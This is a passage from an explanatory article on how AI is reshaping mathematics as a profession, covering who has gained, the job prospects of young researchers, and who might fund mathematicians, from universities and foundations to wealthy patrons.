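Parmy Olson, a Bloomberg columnist writing in the Taipei Times, wants universities to give more credit and funding for teaching, explaining other people's results, and building shared databases and libraries. Baker expects good teaching and exposition to count for more, and calls this a possible benefit of AI. According to DeepTech, on 13 November the board of the German Mathematical Society called on the whole community to create new conditions for young researchers. In the survey, more than half of respondents gave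 their own departments a failing grade for their response to AI.

### Who has gained so far

Established mathematicians can gain a lot from AI. Abhishek Saha, a professor at Queen Mary University of London, used it to do in one day work that would previously have taken weeks. The Decoder reports that he now feels like a "conductor" who no longer has to be the whole orchestra as well. He keeps the most interesting part of the work and hands the drudgery to AI. But if mathematicians like Saha can use AI instead of relying on other people, there is less work for those people, many of whom are doctoral students and postdocs.

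Amateurs such as Price have also gained, because they can now contribute without years of training, but not all of them see AI as an opportunity. Wouter van Doorn, who works in customer service, is among the most active people on the Erdős problems website. According to Quanta Magazine, he took six months off in 2024 to work on mathematics, partly because he wanted to finish his projects while he was still better at it than AI.

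AI companies have also created jobs for mathematicians. According to *Plenty for mathematicians to do* (2025), Ken Ono left academia for Axiom, and Jacob Tsimerman and Ronen Eldan (formerly of the Weizmann Institute) went to OpenAI. All three made their names at universities, so their moves are weak evidence about the job prospects of someone finishing a PhD in 2027.

Two days after the Navier-Stokes announcement, Ono told about 150 students, postdocs and professors in Berkeley that they might be graduating into a profession that no longer existed. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) describes an angry and frustrated audience that interrupted every slide with questions. In Proofs and Prompts' *A Response to “Who will become the new mathematicians of Math 2.0?”* (2026), Álvaro Lozano-Robledo urges colleagues, especially those with tenure, to read an anonymous PhD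 student's doubts about the profession, because many students share them.

### Who would pay

Yang-Hui He compares future mathematicians to listeners who love Bach and scholars who comment on Shakespeare. Both activities are worthwhile, but few people make a living from them. In *Mathematicians need to act*, Tasmin reports a student's similar comparison with photography, which may have destroyed the portrait trade but survives as an art.

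Yang-Hui He's emphasis on answers makes the difficulty worse. Aougab (2026), in *Navigating the AI crisis*, argues that if truth is the main goal, a society should divide its mathematics budget according to how much truth each recipient produces, whether that is a person, a computer model or "a plank of wood". If AI produces more, it should get more of the money. Aougab rejects the premise because he considers mathematics a human practice by definition. Yang-Hui He can avoid the conclusion only by valuing understanding for its own sake, as he does elsewhere, and finding someone to fund it.

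One respondent imagined a university administrator choosing between $2,000 worth of AI use for a professor and $40,000 a year for a postdoc. The comparison is crude, because a postdoc may also teach, mentor students and later become a professor, but an administrator with a tight budget might not count those things. Another respondent suspected that mainly tenured professors were promoting proof digestion, and found it hard to imagine anyone funding it on a large scale.

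In October the Simons Foundation made a small start by announcing a $15 million programme with OpenAI and Anthropic to fund workshops, the checking of AI-assisted results and work on standards. According to DeepTech, critics replied that the money would pay for only a few dozen two-year postdocs and would mostly help to digest the companies' output. OpenAI reportedly spent about the same amount on computing for the Navier-Stokes result alone.

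Optimists have good reasons to think mathematicians will still have work over the next few years. Baker points out that most universities employ so many mathematicians mainly because undergraduates take mathematics courses. Etingof and Gerovitch add that universities change slowly and that donors have set aside endowments for mathematics, which universities generally can't spend on anything else. People with a mathematics PhD have also done well outside academia. Etingof and Gerovitch also see plenty of new work, from repairing and formalizing the existing literature to AI safety.

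Optimists can also point to history. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* recounts the argument that when computers took over many calculations that once counted as research, mathematicians moved on to harder work. They could do this because computers couldn't do the harder work. Mathematicians can move on again only if AI remains worse than people at posing problems or explaining, and it is improving at both.

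Teaching income doesn't depend on that, which makes it the optimists' strongest point. But it may pay for less research than before, because a university could hire people to teach and give them less time for anything else. Teaching income also depends on students choosing mathematics, and one respondent no longer knew how to persuade a high-school student to do so.

In his argument about textbooks, Tao told the Simons Foundation's audience in Philadelphia that applications depend on mature explanations. If he is right, governments and companies that want the applications have another reason to pay mathematicians, because they need the explanations. Funders will need people to write them only as long as people explain better than AI or users trust people more.

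Wealthy patrons could also fund mathematicians. For centuries they supported scholars such as Archimedes, al-Khwarizmi and Galileo, according to Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* (2026). Patronage produced wonderful mathematics but employed very few mathematicians.
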